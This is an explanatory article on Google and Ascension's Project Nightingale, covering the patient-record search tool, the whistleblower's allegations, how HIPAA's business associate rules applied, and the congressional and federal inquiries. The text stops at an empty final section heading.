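# Project Nightingale: Google, Ascension and the US health privacy controversy

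## What was Project Nightingale, and how did it become public?

Project Nightingale was the code name for a collaboration between Google and Ascension, a Catholic non-profit hospital chain based in St Louis, Missouri. Ascension moved patients' medical records to Google's cloud with names attached, and the two companies tested a tool that let doctors and nurses search them. Ascension did not tell its patients. The Wall Street Journal revealed the project on 11 November 2019. Within three days, a federal inquiry had begun, senators had complained, and the Guardian had published a whistleblower's account.

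Ascension was one of the largest health systems in the United States, with 150 hospitals in 21 states and revenue of about $25 billion in the year to June 2019, according to Business Insider's *Google is working with a massive health system to gather data* (2019). It worked with two parts of Google. Google Cloud sells storage, computing power and software to other organisations, and Ascension was its biggest health care customer, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers question Google about collection of health records* (2019). Google Health, led by the physician David Feinberg, coordinated the company's health projects and was building the search tool.

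The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) and its regulations govern how American hospitals, insurers and their contractors may use and share identifiable health records. When a hospital gives such records to a contractor, HIPAA requires a business associate agreement, a contract that limits what the contractor may do with them.

### The work and the search tool

Much of the project was ordinary business. Ascension was moving its data warehouse, and the software that analyses it, from its own machines to a private section of Google's cloud. Until then, Ascension had kept the records in 40 data centres in more than a dozen states, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in KFF Health News' *Fallout From Google's 'Project Nightingale' Revelation* (2019). Ascension's staff were also switching to G Suite, Google's office software. Google said that it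 did similar work for dozens of other health care providers.

The third strand caused the trouble, and the companies were slow to describe it. In a news release issued after the Journal's report, Ascension (2019) said it was exploring uses of artificial intelligence but did not mention a search tool. *Our partnership with Ascension*, a blog post by a Google Cloud president (Shaukat, 2019), described tools for doctors and nurses. Google did not explain that it was piloting a consolidated view of each patient's information until it added questions and answers on 12 November. The companies later piloted this tool, EHR (electronic health record) Search, under the name Care Studio, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google, Ascension continue EHR collaboration by launching new search tool*.

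The tool addressed a real problem. A patient with several chronic illnesses may see specialists at different sites, and each site may keep its notes in a different system. Feinberg wrote in Google's *Tools to help healthcare providers deliver better care* that the average American health system has 18 electronic record systems. In *How Ascension is protecting your health data and improving patient care*, published in January 2020, Ascension's strategy chief, Conrado, wrote that it had thousands of clinical applications exchanging 30 million transactions a day but no single integrated record for a patient. In *Improved EHR search* (2019), Cacchione, a physician and Ascension executive, cited an estimate that caregivers spend two hours on searching and documentation for every hour with a patient. All three men had an interest in defending the project, but Lovett, in *Google demos its EHR-like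 clinical documentation tool*, also pointed to a Mayo Clinic report that linked physician burnout to poor record systems.

EHR Search worked on patient information that Ascension had moved out of those systems and into its own space on Google's cloud, where Google's software mapped and merged the records. A doctor logged in once, typed a patient's name and got an overview with vital signs, laboratory results, medications and notes. Clicking on a value brought up its history as a graph or a table. The search box accepted shorthand and misspellings, looked for related concepts as well as exact matches, and covered scanned documents and faxes, including handwriting. According to documents seen by Forbes, as relayed in Healthcare Innovation's *Reports* (2019), the tool was running by November 2019 in at least one Ascension facility each in Florida and Texas, and Michigan and Tennessee were due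 to follow by the end of the year.

The Journal described a more ambitious system that would receive data as soon as a nurse or doctor entered it, then suggest treatment plans, extra tests or another doctor for the patient's team. The testers' user guide, as Business Insider described it, dealt with search and display, so the suggestions look more like a plan than a feature of the pilot.

In a December reply to three senators, Google (2019) explained why its staff needed to see real patients' records. It said that it had developed the tool on synthetic data and other data from outside Ascension, but that real hospital records contain misspellings, several names for the same thing, scribbles and faxes, and differ from one health system to the next. Engineers therefore adjusted the software on Ascension's records and checked that it sorted and displayed them accurately and safely. This is a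 good argument for using real records, since a search tool that attaches a result to the wrong patient is dangerous, but a weaker one for letting any particular number of people see them. Feinberg promised technology that would reduce the number of engineers who needed access.

### From the contract to the newspapers

Google told the senators that the companies signed their business associate agreement in August 2018. Some secondary accounts date the first talks to early 2019, which cannot be right if the agreement was signed in 2018. The confusion may come from the search tool, since HIT Consultant (2019), drawing on Forbes, reported that work on it had been under way since February 2019. According to internal documents that Business Insider read, the partnership started in late 2018 and activity surged in the summer and autumn of 2019. Google did not tell the senators when the first records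 arrived and referred that question to Ascension.

Google says it first announced its work with Ascension on 25 July 2019, when its parent company, Alphabet, published its second-quarter results. On the call with investors, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Google Cloud's AI products were helping the drug company Sanofi speed up drug discovery and helping Ascension improve "the healthcare experience and outcomes". His prepared remarks covered Ascension in half a sentence and did not mention patient records, a search tool or Nightingale (Alphabet, *Q2 2019 Earnings Call*, 2019).

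The Journal's report of Monday 11 November drew on internal documents and people familiar with the project. In passages that Healthcare Innovation quoted, the Journal said the data amounted to a complete health history, with names and dates of birth, and that nobody had notified patients or doctors. Some Ascension employees had raised technical and ethical questions about how the companies were collecting and sharing the data. Ascension's release and Google's blog post came out the same day, and both companies maintained that the work complied with HIPAA.

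On 12 November the Guardian published the claims of an anonymous whistleblower who worked on the project. The whistleblower had also posted a video, with slides and other files, on Dailymotion. According to DOTmed, the newspaper did not know the whistleblower's identity. Two days later the Guardian ran an article by the whistleblower. Fox Business' *Google whistleblower writes anonymous Guardian op-ed with concerns over Ascension project* reproduces passages in which the whistleblower wrote of growing concern about security and privacy, and of colleagues who shared it. By then the Office for Civil Rights, the federal office that enforces HIPAA, had opened its inquiry.

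Computing's *Google in deal to transfer full medical records from US healthcare company* wrongly reported that the companies had signed the deal that Monday. Google said it had business associate agreements with Ascension from the start of the work, and the Journal reported that the project had begun the previous year.

### How many patients, and how many people with access

Press reports disagreed on how many patients' files had already been transferred. SoftwareReviews' *Google Has Personal Medical Data of Up to 50 Million Americans*, summarising the Guardian, put the number at about 10 million and said the total could reach 50 million by March 2020. Business Insider's unnamed source said 20 million, with the other 30 million to follow by February.

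| Number | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 million | Patients in the whole planned transfer | The Journal, in KFF Health News; the whistleblower, in Computing |
| About 10 million | Patients whose records had already moved | The Guardian, in SoftwareReviews |
| About 20 million | Patients whose records had already moved | A source of Business Insider |
| About 150 | Google employees with access to records | The Journal ("at least 150"), in Healthcare Innovation; internal documents seen by Business Insider ("close to 150") |
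| About 250 | People working on the project, which drew on both companies | The whistleblower, in Fox Business |

The Guardian's documents may have been older than Business Insider's information, though neither account makes this clear. Google did not give the senators a total. Google engineers could not necessarily open a record just because it was in the cloud. The Journal's source said that the 150 or so employees could access much of the data on tens of millions of patients. Two months later, Conrado wrote that the teams on the search pilot could see the records of only a subset of Ascension's patients, but he did not say how large the subset was.

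### The whistleblower's objections

The whistleblower's main concerns in the article were whether patients knew about the transfer and whether they should be able to opt in or out. Patients did not know, and neither company claimed that they did. Conrado (2019), in *Technology that improves patients’ lives, caregivers’ experience*, listed the people Ascension had informed: administrative and clinical leaders, the heads of its employed physician group, and nurses and clinicians at the sites testing the tool. All of them worked in Ascension's own network. Google told the senators that notifying patients was Ascension's responsibility and pointed to the chain's general Notice of Privacy Practices. The lawyer Roger Cohen told Business Insider that patients typically sign a form acknowledging such a notice when they join a health system, and that the difference in this case was Google's involvement.

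The Journal overstated the secrecy in reporting that doctors did not know about the project either. According to Business Insider's source, about 2,000 of the roughly 40,000 doctors and nurses in Ascension's hospitals knew because the companies had asked them to test the search tool.

Google responded to questions about opting out in December, saying that patients do not choose whether their doctor uses an outside billing service or a record system on someone else's servers. It said that letting some patients withdraw would force clinicians to search several systems and could endanger patients. This is a reasonable answer about storage, but the whistleblower was also worried about Google's employees reading the records. A hospital could in principle keep a patient's file in the cloud without letting the engineers see it, but Google did not address that possibility.

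Google conceded that the records were not de-identified, meaning that they still contained details that identify patients. A spokesperson confirmed to Business Insider that employees had access to identified data. In defence, Feinberg pointed to the controls on access, writing in his Google post that the staff concerned were few, that they had training in HIPAA and medical ethics, and that Ascension approved each of them individually and for a limited time. Critics could point to the Mayo Clinic, which had signed with Google that September and had said that it would remove identifying information from any data used to develop new technology before sending it. The two cases are not quite parallel, because a doctor cannot look up a patient in a live search tool if the names have been removed.

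The whistleblower also told the Guardian that the data was being "haphazardly transferred" without proper safeguards. The leaked papers partly supported this. According to Silicon Republic's *Whistleblower*, notes of a project meeting show that an Ascension employee was worried about individuals downloading patient data and wanted everyone trained to prevent it. The notes also record a concern that the project might breach HIPAA. The New York Times separately saw internal documents in which Ascension employees worried that Google staff had been able to download data, according to Advisory Board's *Google, Ascension have teamed up to analyze health records of millions* (2019).

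Google replied that it kept Ascension's data in an isolated, encrypted space, logged who had opened what, and had outside audits. Feinberg added that technical controls were in place to prevent data from leaving that space. This is in some tension with an employee's view that preventing it depended on training, although the meeting may have taken place before the controls were complete. The note is evidence only of a worry about a leak, and Google told the senators that it knew of no breach. Google answered a narrower complaint less directly. The whistleblower said that health care providers in earlier moves to Google's cloud had kept sole control of encryption, but Ascension had not. In his questions and answers, Shaukat promised "dedicated keys" but did not identify who held them.

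The most serious allegations concerned what Google might do later. The video divided the project into four "pillars". In the first two, Ascension's data moved to the cloud, including names, and in the third, Google used it to build a framework there. In the fourth, according to the whistleblower, Google would mine the records, run AI on them, sell or share data with third parties and build profiles of patients for health advertising. Google denied the advertising claim. It said its contract barred any use of the data except to provide services to Ascension, and that it would not combine the records with data on its own consumers. Both Computing and E-Commerce Times' *‘Nightingale Project’ to Turn Over Millions of Medical Records to Google* attributed the fourth pillar to the whistleblower's narration, and neither quoted a contract or plan supporting it. There was more evidence for the claim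 about AI, since Ascension itself spoke of exploring AI and the Journal reported that employees of Google Brain, a research division, had access to the data. Feinberg told Bloomberg that no patient data was going into Google's AI research. His statement and the Journal's report may both be true, since staff from a research division can work on a search product.

### Secrecy and revenue

Google and Ascension objected strongly to the word "secret". Conrado called the work "anything but secret", and both companies cited the July earnings call and the briefings for clinicians. Google said the code name was routine for products still in early testing. Feinberg had also talked about the search tool at a health industry conference in October. Investors, people in the industry and some of Ascension's staff had therefore heard something about the work, but Pichai did not say in his prepared remarks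 in July that Google employees could read Ascension patients' records.

The dispute about money began when the Journal, citing internal documents, reported that Ascension hoped to mine the data for additional tests that patients might need "or other ways in which the system could generate more revenue from patients". One outlet also published a chart that appeared to show an Ascension process leading to bills for more or different procedures. Conrado wrote that this was "simply not the case". In January 2020 he said that increasing patient billings "was never and will not be" an objective, and that he expected the analysis to lower the cost of care by directing patients to effective treatment earlier. He did not offer another explanation of the chart. The Journal's documents and Conrado's denial are hard to reconcile, perhaps because an extra test can both help a patient and generate revenue.

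Google's commercial interest is clearer. The Journal reported that Google had put dozens of engineers on the project without charging for them, because it hoped to sell similar products to other health systems. Shaukat answered that Google was charging Ascension under a commercial contract, but he disclosed no prices. The two accounts could both be true if Ascension paid for cloud services and Google did the work on the search tool for free. In December Google assured the senators that if other customers used the tool, it would not contain Ascension's patient records.

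## Did US law allow this without patients' consent?

US law broadly allowed this. HIPAA lets a hospital give identifiable records to a contractor without asking patients if the two have a suitable written agreement and the contractor uses the records for the hospital's purposes. Google and Ascension had such an agreement. Whether everything Google did counted as work for Ascension is harder to settle, because it depends on contract terms that Google described but did not attach to its reply to the senators.

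### How the contractor rules work

HIPAA's privacy rules bar a covered entity (a health care provider, insurer or clearing house that HIPAA regulates directly) from using or disclosing protected health information unless the rules permit it. Protected health information is identifiable health information held by a covered entity or its contractors. The widest permission covers treatment, payment and health care operations. "Operations" includes quality improvement, staff training, auditing, business planning and general administration, among other activities. A hospital may ask for patients' consent for any of these uses, but it does not have to. It does need a patient's signed authorisation to sell their records or use them for most kinds of marketing, so the health advertising that the whistleblower feared would have required each patient's written permission.

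Ascension could therefore use its own records to treat patients and run its hospitals. It brought in Google under another provision, which lets a covered entity share records with a business associate, a contractor that creates, receives, maintains or transmits protected health information on its behalf. The hospital must first get a written assurance that the contractor will safeguard the information, but here too it does not need the patient's consent.

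The rules require the agreement to set out what the contractor may do with the records. It cannot authorise anything that the hospital could not lawfully do itself, except that the contractor may use the records for its own "proper management and administration" and may combine several clients' data to produce analyses for those clients' operations. The contractor must also report breaches and unauthorised uses to the hospital, hold subcontractors to the same restrictions and give the federal health department access to its books. When the contract ends, it must return or destroy the records if that is feasible.

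Google was answerable to regulators as well as to Ascension. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) applies HIPAA's standards to business associates where the rules provide for it. O'Reilly's article for the American Medical Association, *Google-Ascension deal comes as concerns rise on use of health data*, noted that a contractor can be directly liable for failing to protect records. *Privacy protections to encourage use of health-relevant digital data* (McGraw and Mandl, 2021) added that Google had to follow any further restrictions Ascension had written into the agreement.

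After the signing, HIPAA's security rules still require safeguards for electronic records, and its minimum necessary rule still requires both parties to make reasonable efforts to limit the information they use or share to what the task needs. A doctor who requests a record to treat someone is exempt from that limit. Ascension's disclosures to Google were not exempt, because Google is not a health care provider. Google accepted in its December reply that a contractor may receive only the minimum necessary.

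### What patients had to be told

A hospital must give patients a Notice of Privacy Practices. According to guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the notice must explain in plain language how the hospital may use and disclose health information, patients' rights, the hospital's legal duties, and whom to contact. Compliancy Group's *What is 45 CFR 164.520?*, a page by a firm that sells compliance services, adds that the notice must describe the types of use for treatment, payment and operations, with at least one example. Neither list includes contractors' names, so a hospital can simply write that it shares information with companies that help run its services.

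The hospital must give the patient the notice by the time it first treats them and make a good-faith effort to get a signed acknowledgement. The signature confirms that the patient received the notice but does not give consent. If the hospital cannot get a signature, it need only record its attempt and the reason. The hospital must issue a revised notice when it makes a material change to its privacy practices, but using a new supplier for a kind of work the notice already covers is not obviously such a change.

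The notice has some legal force, since a hospital may not use records in ways inconsistent with it. Google relied on Ascension's notice in its reply to the senators, but a notice could comply with the law without telling patients that Google employees might open their files.

### The hospital that had no contract

Federal investigators faulted another Google customer in a case involving far fewer patients. Pagosa Springs Medical Center, a Colorado hospital with 11 inpatient beds, kept patient information in a web-based scheduling calendar from Google. According to HHS's *Resolution Agreement*, investigators concluded that the hospital had made two improper disclosures, each involving at least 557 patients. It had failed to deactivate a former employee's username and password, which exposed patient information on two days in 2013. It had also disclosed patient information to Google without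 a business associate agreement.

The hospital paid $111,400 and accepted a two-year corrective plan without admitting liability. National Law Review's *Google and Terminated Employee Had Impermissible Access to ePHI* (2018) reported the settlement that December, four months after Ascension and Google made their own agreement. The payment covered both disclosures, so it doesn't show how much was for the missing contract. The corrective plan required the hospital to make someone responsible for getting an agreement signed before any contractor received protected health information, and to limit what contractors received to the minimum necessary.

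HHS objected that Pagosa Springs had given Google the calendar data without the written assurance, but did not accuse Google of misusing the data. Ascension planned to move the records of up to 50 million people to Google, and it had a contract with that assurance. HIPAA does not limit how many patients' records a contractor may hold. Whether a hospital may share records with a contractor depends on the contract, though the number of patients affects how much damage a breach could do and may bear on whether access was excessive.

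### Was all of it a service to Ascension?

Storing Ascension's records and building a search tool for its clinicians were clearly services to Ascension. But Google also hoped to sell the tool to other hospitals, so when its engineers used Ascension's records to adjust the software, they could be improving Google's product as well as serving Ascension.

When HHS wrote the privacy rules, it told a commenter worried about data mining by contractors that the agreement must explicitly identify the permitted uses and that the contractor may use the information only for those (quoted by the law firm Morgan Lewis, 2014). By that standard, teaching the software to read Ascension's faxes is a service to Ascension even if Google gains experience from it, but searching the same records for ideas for a product Ascension had not ordered is not. Google could argue that such a search was part of the "proper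 management and administration" of its own business, but that phrase is about running a company and probably doesn't cover developing products for other customers. Google told the senators that it did no research or analysis outside its services to Ascension.

The Journal reported that Google was not charging for the engineers' work. If Google supplied this work in return for access to the records, a regulator could have asked whether this was an unauthorised sale. HIPAA defines a sale of records as a disclosure for which the hospital receives remuneration, directly or indirectly, from the recipient. Sharing with a contractor is exempt if the only payment goes from the hospital to the contractor. Google said it was not paying Ascension for the data. But the rule on sales refers to "remuneration", while the rule on marketing refers to "financial remuneration", which suggests that payment in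 kind could count as a sale. This argument is speculative, because free work on a pilot is also an ordinary way to win a customer.

### Did Google's staff see too much?

The minimum necessary rule does not stop a hospital from moving complete records, because both a cloud archive and a tool that shows doctors a patient's whole history need them. The rule more seriously limits the engineers' access. They needed some real records to check the software, but it is much less clear that they all needed access as broad as the Journal's source described.

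Ascension had some protection because the rules in the eCFR also let a hospital treat a request from a professional who is its business associate as the minimum necessary, if it is reasonable to rely on that request. Ascension also approved Google's staff individually, but this is weaker protection because it does not limit how much each person can see. The senators asked how many employees had access, which divisions they worked in and whether one of them could look up an acquaintance. Google gave no number, named no divisions and did not directly answer the question about acquaintances. Besides its logs and audits, it described access based on job function and a rule that no engineer working alone could change the code. These are sensible security measures, but they do not show how much of the data each person needed.

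This is the weak point in the companies' defence where a violation seems most plausible. It is also the hardest for an outsider to judge, because the evidence is in access logs and job descriptions.

### Could Google strip the names and keep the data?

HIPAA's privacy rules do not apply to records de-identified to its standard. A hospital may give a contractor identifiable records to de-identify, even if the hospital has no use for the result. Ascension could therefore have lawfully allowed Google to make a de-identified copy and use it to develop products. If their agreement did not permit Google to make that copy, doing so would have been an unauthorised use of the records.

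Google's reply does not make clear which of these applied. Google said it had developed EHR Search without Ascension's data, which is a clear answer for that tool. It added that the data behind such products could include de-identified records, and research data obtained under protocols approved by an institutional review board, a committee that reviews the ethics of research on people. But it did not identify the source of the de-identified records, and many of its broader assurances were about protected health information, which does not include de-identified records.

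The September 2025 version of Google's standard HIPAA agreement for cloud customers allows Google to use protected health information only on the customer's behalf, for Google's own management and administration, or as the law requires. It has no clause allowing Google to de-identify records for itself. That is mildly reassuring, but the agreement is poor evidence of what Ascension signed in 2018. It does not apply to customers who signed a separate agreement offline, and it refers to a main services contract that could contain further permissions.

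De-identification also protects patients less than the word suggests. HIPAA requires the risk of identifying a patient to be very low, not zero, and McGraw and Mandl point out that regulators cannot hold recipients of de-identified data accountable for unauthorised re-identification. The concern is greater when the recipient, like Google, already holds a lot of other information about the public. Stricter state privacy laws, which HIPAA leaves in force, can fill some of the gap. According to Trinidad, Platt and Kardia (2020), in *The public’s comfort with sharing health data with third-party commercial companies*, Texas, where at least one Ascension facility was using the search tool, prohibits re-identification under any circumstances and extends its medical privacy law to any organisation that stores protected health information.

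### Could it keep the models or the know-how?

The senators asked whether Google was allowed to use anything derived from the project other than the records themselves, such as machine learning models built from patient data, for other customers. Google answered that protected health information was "not incorporated into the underlying algorithms and machine-learning models" in EHR Search, but did not address whether the contract would have allowed such use.

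Much useful knowledge is neither a patient record nor a model. Suppose an engineer notices from Ascension's notes that doctors abbreviate a drug's name in an unexpected way, and adds the abbreviation to the software. The correction contains nothing about any patient. HIPAA's duty to return or destroy information at the end of a contract applies to protected health information, so Google could probably keep the correction and sell the improved product. A model that could reproduce passages from patients' notes might still contain protected health information, so the duty might apply to it.

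Most software suppliers learn from their customers in this way, and a ban would be hard to enforce. But Google could still gain something of value from the project while honoring the assurance that no patient data would reach other customers. O'Reilly treated this as an open policy question, asking whether contractors should be allowed to build commercial AI tools from such records and whether patients should have to give specific consent first.

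### Sharing for research: Dinerstein v. Google

A hospital can also share records with a technology company for research, which HIPAA treats separately from hiring a contractor. The University of Chicago did this when it gave Google several years of patient records for work on software to predict medical outcomes. The university had removed names but left in treatment dates and free-text notes. In June 2019 Matt Dinerstein, a former patient of its medical centre, sued the university and Google. He argued that Google could identify patients by combining the records with other information it held, such as their phones' locations. The case was pending when Nightingale became public, as Trinidad and colleagues mention.

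HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so Dinerstein relied mainly on state law, including claims for breach of contract and invasion of privacy. A district court dismissed the case in 2020. In July 2023 the federal appeals court in Chicago, the Seventh Circuit, also ruled against him, but on the ground that he had not shown a concrete injury, which federal courts require before they can hear a case. He had not alleged that Google had identified him or tried to, and its agreement with the university forbade it to try. The court found the risk that Google might identify him in future too speculative. It also held that a broken promise of confidentiality was not enough without resulting harm, and it rejected his argument that he had suffered a financial loss because his data had commercial value.

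The appeal court did not decide whether the university had been entitled to share the records. Its reasoning also would not fully apply to Nightingale, because Ascension's records still had names attached and a patient would not have needed to speculate about re-identification. The patient would still have had to show a concrete injury, and might have struggled to find out whether any Google employee had opened their file. The result leaves HIPAA enforcement largely to regulators, even when a patient learns about the sharing.

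### Is a lawful contract enough?

Schneble, Elger and Shaw (2020), in *Google's Project Nightingale highlights the necessity of data science ethics review*, accepted that the project broke no health data law but criticised it. They argued that Ascension had breached patients' confidentiality and had neither asked for their consent nor anonymised the records before sending them. They called HIPAA's provision for business associates a loophole and wanted ethics committees to review companies' data projects as they review medical research at universities.

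Their legal conclusion was too confident, given how little of the contract was public. Their demand for explicit consent before anyone stores or processes health data would also affect every hospital that keeps its records on a supplier's computers. The case for independent review is stronger, because ethics committees mainly oversee research, and Ascension and Google treated the pilot as a service to the hospital. A project could therefore involve tens of millions of patients without any independent body having to check whether the access was justified.

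McGraw and Mandl similarly favored review but had much less faith in consent. They wrote that people agree to long notices they have not read, and that relying on consent shifts the burden of protecting privacy from institutions to individuals. They proposed independent data ethics boards, including outsiders, to review uses of both identifiable and de-identified data, whether or not the uses were for research. They acknowledged that such boards could fail through conflicts of interest or industry capture, and noted that Google had dissolved its own AI ethics board soon after setting it up.

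Before the controversy, in May and June 2019, 1,841 American adults from a nationally representative panel answered survey questions that Trinidad and colleagues analysed. About 53% were fairly or very comfortable with a commercial company using their DNA and health information to improve cancer diagnosis and treatment for other patients. Only 24% felt that way about a company selling de-identified information to a drug maker, and just under 30% about a company storing their DNA and health information. Slightly more than half said it was fairly or very true that their health system respected their privacy.

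Nightingale combined storage by a company, one of the less popular activities, with a tool meant to improve care. The survey does not show how people would have judged that combination, because its questions were about cancer and DNA, and none described a hospital's cloud supplier working under a restrictive contract. Trinidad and colleagues suggested that health systems could make people more comfortable by emphasising the benefits to patients. They may be right, but they compared attitudes to different uses of data and did not test whether explaining the same use better would change anyone's mind.

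The companies replied to such criticism that the arrangement was routine, and Wall Street Journal reporting from January 2020 gave them some support. The Journal found that Google's agreements let it view or analyse tens of millions of patient records across at least three-quarters of the states, and that hospitals had also given Microsoft, IBM and Amazon the ability to see identifiable information. Microsoft and Providence, a Washington state hospital system, were developing cancer algorithms from doctors' notes that contained identifying details. Some Amazon employees could see identifiable records at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle. IBM's agreement with Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston allowed the hospital to share such data for specific requests, but the hospital had not done so and had no plans to.

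These deals were legally similar, but they differed in how much the technology companies could see and what they could do with it. The Brigham's restraint suggests that broad access to named records was optional for at least some kinds of work. Patients may also not know about a practice even if it is common. The Journal reported that hospitals and technology companies had not always disclosed the extent of the access when they announced their deals.

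Google argued that letting patients opt out could endanger them, and it told the senators that patients "typically cannot opt out" of disclosures to contractors. That is correct as a description of patients' rights. But under the rules in the eCFR, a hospital may agree to restrict how it uses or shares a patient's information, and it is then bound by that agreement. Ascension could have used such agreements to keep the records of patients who objected away from Google's engineers, though HIPAA did not require it to offer them.

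## What did Congress and the health department learn, and what changed?

Congress's public inquiries produced one substantial document, a five-page reply in which Google left several basic facts for Ascension to provide. No official result of the health department's inquiry is publicly known. Google kept the search tool after the controversy but disbanded the division that built it. American hospitals can still give contractors identifiable records without patients' consent.

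### The first inquiries

Several senators criticised the project on 12 November 2019, the day after the Journal's report. Mark Warner of Virginia went furthest, urging Congress or HHS to halt it pending an investigation, according to Journal coverage excerpted by KFF Health News, but the companies continued the project.

A day later a spokesperson confirmed to Healthcare Dive (2019) that the Office for Civil Rights was opening an investigation. Its director, Roger Severino, said the office wanted to know more about "this mass collection of individuals' medical records" and what it meant for privacy under HIPAA. His wording was hardly neutral, but he did not accuse either company of breaking the law. His office was better placed to investigate than the members of Congress who had written letters, because HIPAA contractors must make their records available to the department. Investigators could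 have asked for the contract and the access logs, which would show how much Google's staff could see.

On 18 November four senior Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, including its chairman, Frank Pallone, wrote to the chief executives of both companies. According to the committee Democrats' *E&C Leaders Want Answers from Ascension and Google on Health Data Sharing* (2019), the four cited reports that employees across Google and its parent company could download patients' information. They doubted that Google, given its history with its own users' privacy, would be a good steward of medical records. They requested briefings by 6 December on what data Ascension was sharing, who could see it and what patients knew. Such briefings can be private, and it is unclear whether these took place. Another House Democrat, Pramila Jayapal, also sent questions to Google and Alphabet, according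 to HIPAA Journal's *Rep. Jayapal Seeks Answers from Google and Alphabet on Ascension Partnership*.

The most detailed questions came on 20 November from Senators Richard Blumenthal, Elizabeth Warren and Bill Cassidy, a Republican physician who met Google's representatives the same day. *Cassidy, Senate Colleagues Demand Answers in Google, Ascension Health Data Harvesting* (Office of Senator Bill Cassidy, 2019) reproduces their letter, which raised concerns about competition as well as privacy. The senators feared that Google would use the records to build AI systems for sale elsewhere in health care and in advertising, and they were also worried about its plan to buy Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers.

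The senators repeated two allegations that deserved more attention than they got. One was that Google engineers had appeared to raise concerns, as late as September 2019, that the company's cloud platform did not uniformly comply with HIPAA's privacy rule. The other was that Google had pitched Nightingale in a leaked presentation as a way to address "missed opportunities for revenue". If the senators read the presentation correctly, Google had promoted using the data to raise revenue, which Ascension also hoped to do. Yet the senators did not ask about this directly in any of their numbered questions.

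Senators Amy Klobuchar and Lisa Murkowski sent the health secretary, Alex Azar, four questions, which Klobuchar's office published. They asked what the Office for Civil Rights had requested from the companies, whether Google's staff had received HIPAA training, and whether HHS knew of any effort by Google to use the data beyond providing tools for Ascension. They also asked whether HHS agreed with the "broad interpretation" of HIPAA that let Google receive records as a business associate without patients' consent.

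The rules clearly allow such sharing, so a yes to that last question would have added little. The senators came closer to the difficulty when they quoted the principle that a contractor may not use records for its "independent use or purposes". Every hospital with a similar contract would have benefited from an official view on whether improving a product that Google hoped to sell elsewhere counted as independent use.

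### What Google told the senators

Google answered Blumenthal, Warren and Cassidy on 6 December in a letter responding to 17 numbered questions, some with several parts. Fierce Healthcare's *Google defends use of patient data on Capitol Hill* attributes the letter to David Feinberg.

| Subject | Google's answer | Still unknown afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | No use of the data to target people with advertisements, and no intention of it | The wording of the contract |
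| Payment | Google was not paying Ascension for the data | What Ascension was paying Google |
| Search and location data | The agreement barred Google from combining these with patient records | The wording of the contract |
| Staff access | Ascension approved each employee individually | How many employees, and from which divisions |
| Breaches | None known that risked exposing records to outsiders | Any improper access by Google's own staff |
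| Third parties | Google had shared nothing beyond its own workforce | Whether it planned to use subcontractors |
| Telling patients | Ascension's responsibility | What Ascension had told them about Google |
| Number of patients | A matter for Ascension | The number |
| Types of data | A matter for Ascension | The full list |

Google's denials about advertising and payment deserve some weight, because it made them in writing while federal investigators could ask to see the contract, and a false answer would have been a foolish risk. But Google had an interest in how the deal was seen, and outsiders could not read the contract to check its account.

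Google's assurance about breaches did not cover improper access by its own staff. The senators had asked about breaches that could let an "outside party" obtain health information, and Google answered in the same terms, which would not include an employee who looked up a neighbour's file.

One of Google's plainest answers is hard to interpret. The senators asked in a single question whether Google would use the data for targeted advertisements or to identify services to target at specific individuals. Google replied "No." Taken literally, that would also rule out the system the Journal had described, which would suggest extra tests and treatments for particular patients. Google may have thought the whole question was about marketing.

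Google did not directly answer some of the senators' other questions. When they asked whether the contract restricted Ascension from telling patients about the data sharing, Google replied that it understood Ascension had disclosed the agreement's existence and had a privacy notice. It did not say whether the records included genetic information. Asked if it had informed any federal or state regulator, it said it was happy to cooperate with questions about the pilot. Asked to list its agreements with other health care organisations, it linked to a page of cloud customers and described only the Ascension pilot. It said its work for Ascension was "designed to adhere" to HIPAA and other regulations, but did not address the concerns its engineers had reportedly raised.

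Google had some grounds for referring questions to Ascension. The records belonged to its customer's patients, and HIPAA makes the hospital responsible for the privacy notice. But Google ran the servers and could surely have given a rough number of patients and listed the main types of data. If the contract forbade this, Google could have told the senators so.

### The follow-up to Ascension

Google's reply did not satisfy the three senators, who published it on 3 March 2020 and wrote to Ascension's chief executive, Joseph Impicciche. They asked for the exact number of records that Google had received and the full list of patient-level information, according to *Warren, Blumenthal, Cassidy Press Giant Health Systems Provider Ascension on Patient Data-Sharing* (2020), from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. Fierce Healthcare reports that they also asked whether patients had received advance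 notice or could opt out, how many Google employees had access and how those employees got approval. The senators accepted that making records easier to share and search would almost certainly improve care, but they objected to Google's part in it, which they thought needed scrutiny.

The senators set a deadline of 23 March, ten days after the federal government declared a national emergency over COVID-19. No reply from Ascension is publicly known. The senators had sent a letter, not a subpoena, so Ascension had no legal duty to answer, and the pandemic had given hospitals more urgent work that month. Without an answer, the public had to rely on press reports and unnamed sources for the number of patients whose records had been transferred.

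### How did the federal inquiry end?

*Addressing Bias, Privacy, Security, and Patient Autonomy in Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Driven Healthcare* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) states that HHS investigated Nightingale and found no HIPAA violations. This may be right, but the article's only reference for its account of the project is a 2010 law review article by Paul Ohm on the failure of anonymisation, published nine years before the inquiry began. The article also states that the project involved the transfer of over 50 million patient records, whereas the 2019 reports said the project was planned to cover up to 50 million patients. It is a broad review of health privacy around the world, with a paragraph on this case, and is poor evidence of what investigators concluded.

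HHS's *Resolution Agreements*, a list of HIPAA settlements and penalties up to August 2025, has no entry that names Google or Ascension. The list doesn't rule out a settlement, because some headings omit the organisation's name. The Pagosa Springs case, for example, appears only as a Colorado hospital that failed to end a former employee's access. But a settlement with Google or Ascension over Nightingale would have been national news, so there probably wasn't one.

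That does not mean HHS found that the companies complied. HHS can also resolve a case informally, by accepting evidence of compliance or getting an organisation to correct a problem. Investigators might have cleared the companies, asked for tighter access controls, or dropped the matter during the pandemic. A penalty is now very unlikely because HHS generally has six years from a violation to begin proceedings, and the disputed conduct dates from 2018 and 2019.

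In July 2021, the journalist Todd Feathers filed a Freedom of Information Act request for every question the Office for Civil Rights had sent to the companies in its inquiry and everything they had sent back (Feathers, 2021, *Project Nightingale investigation documents*). HHS still listed the request as "In Process" in April 2024. That correspondence would be the best available evidence on the points Google left out of its reply to the senators, particularly the number of employees with access.

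### What became of the search tool

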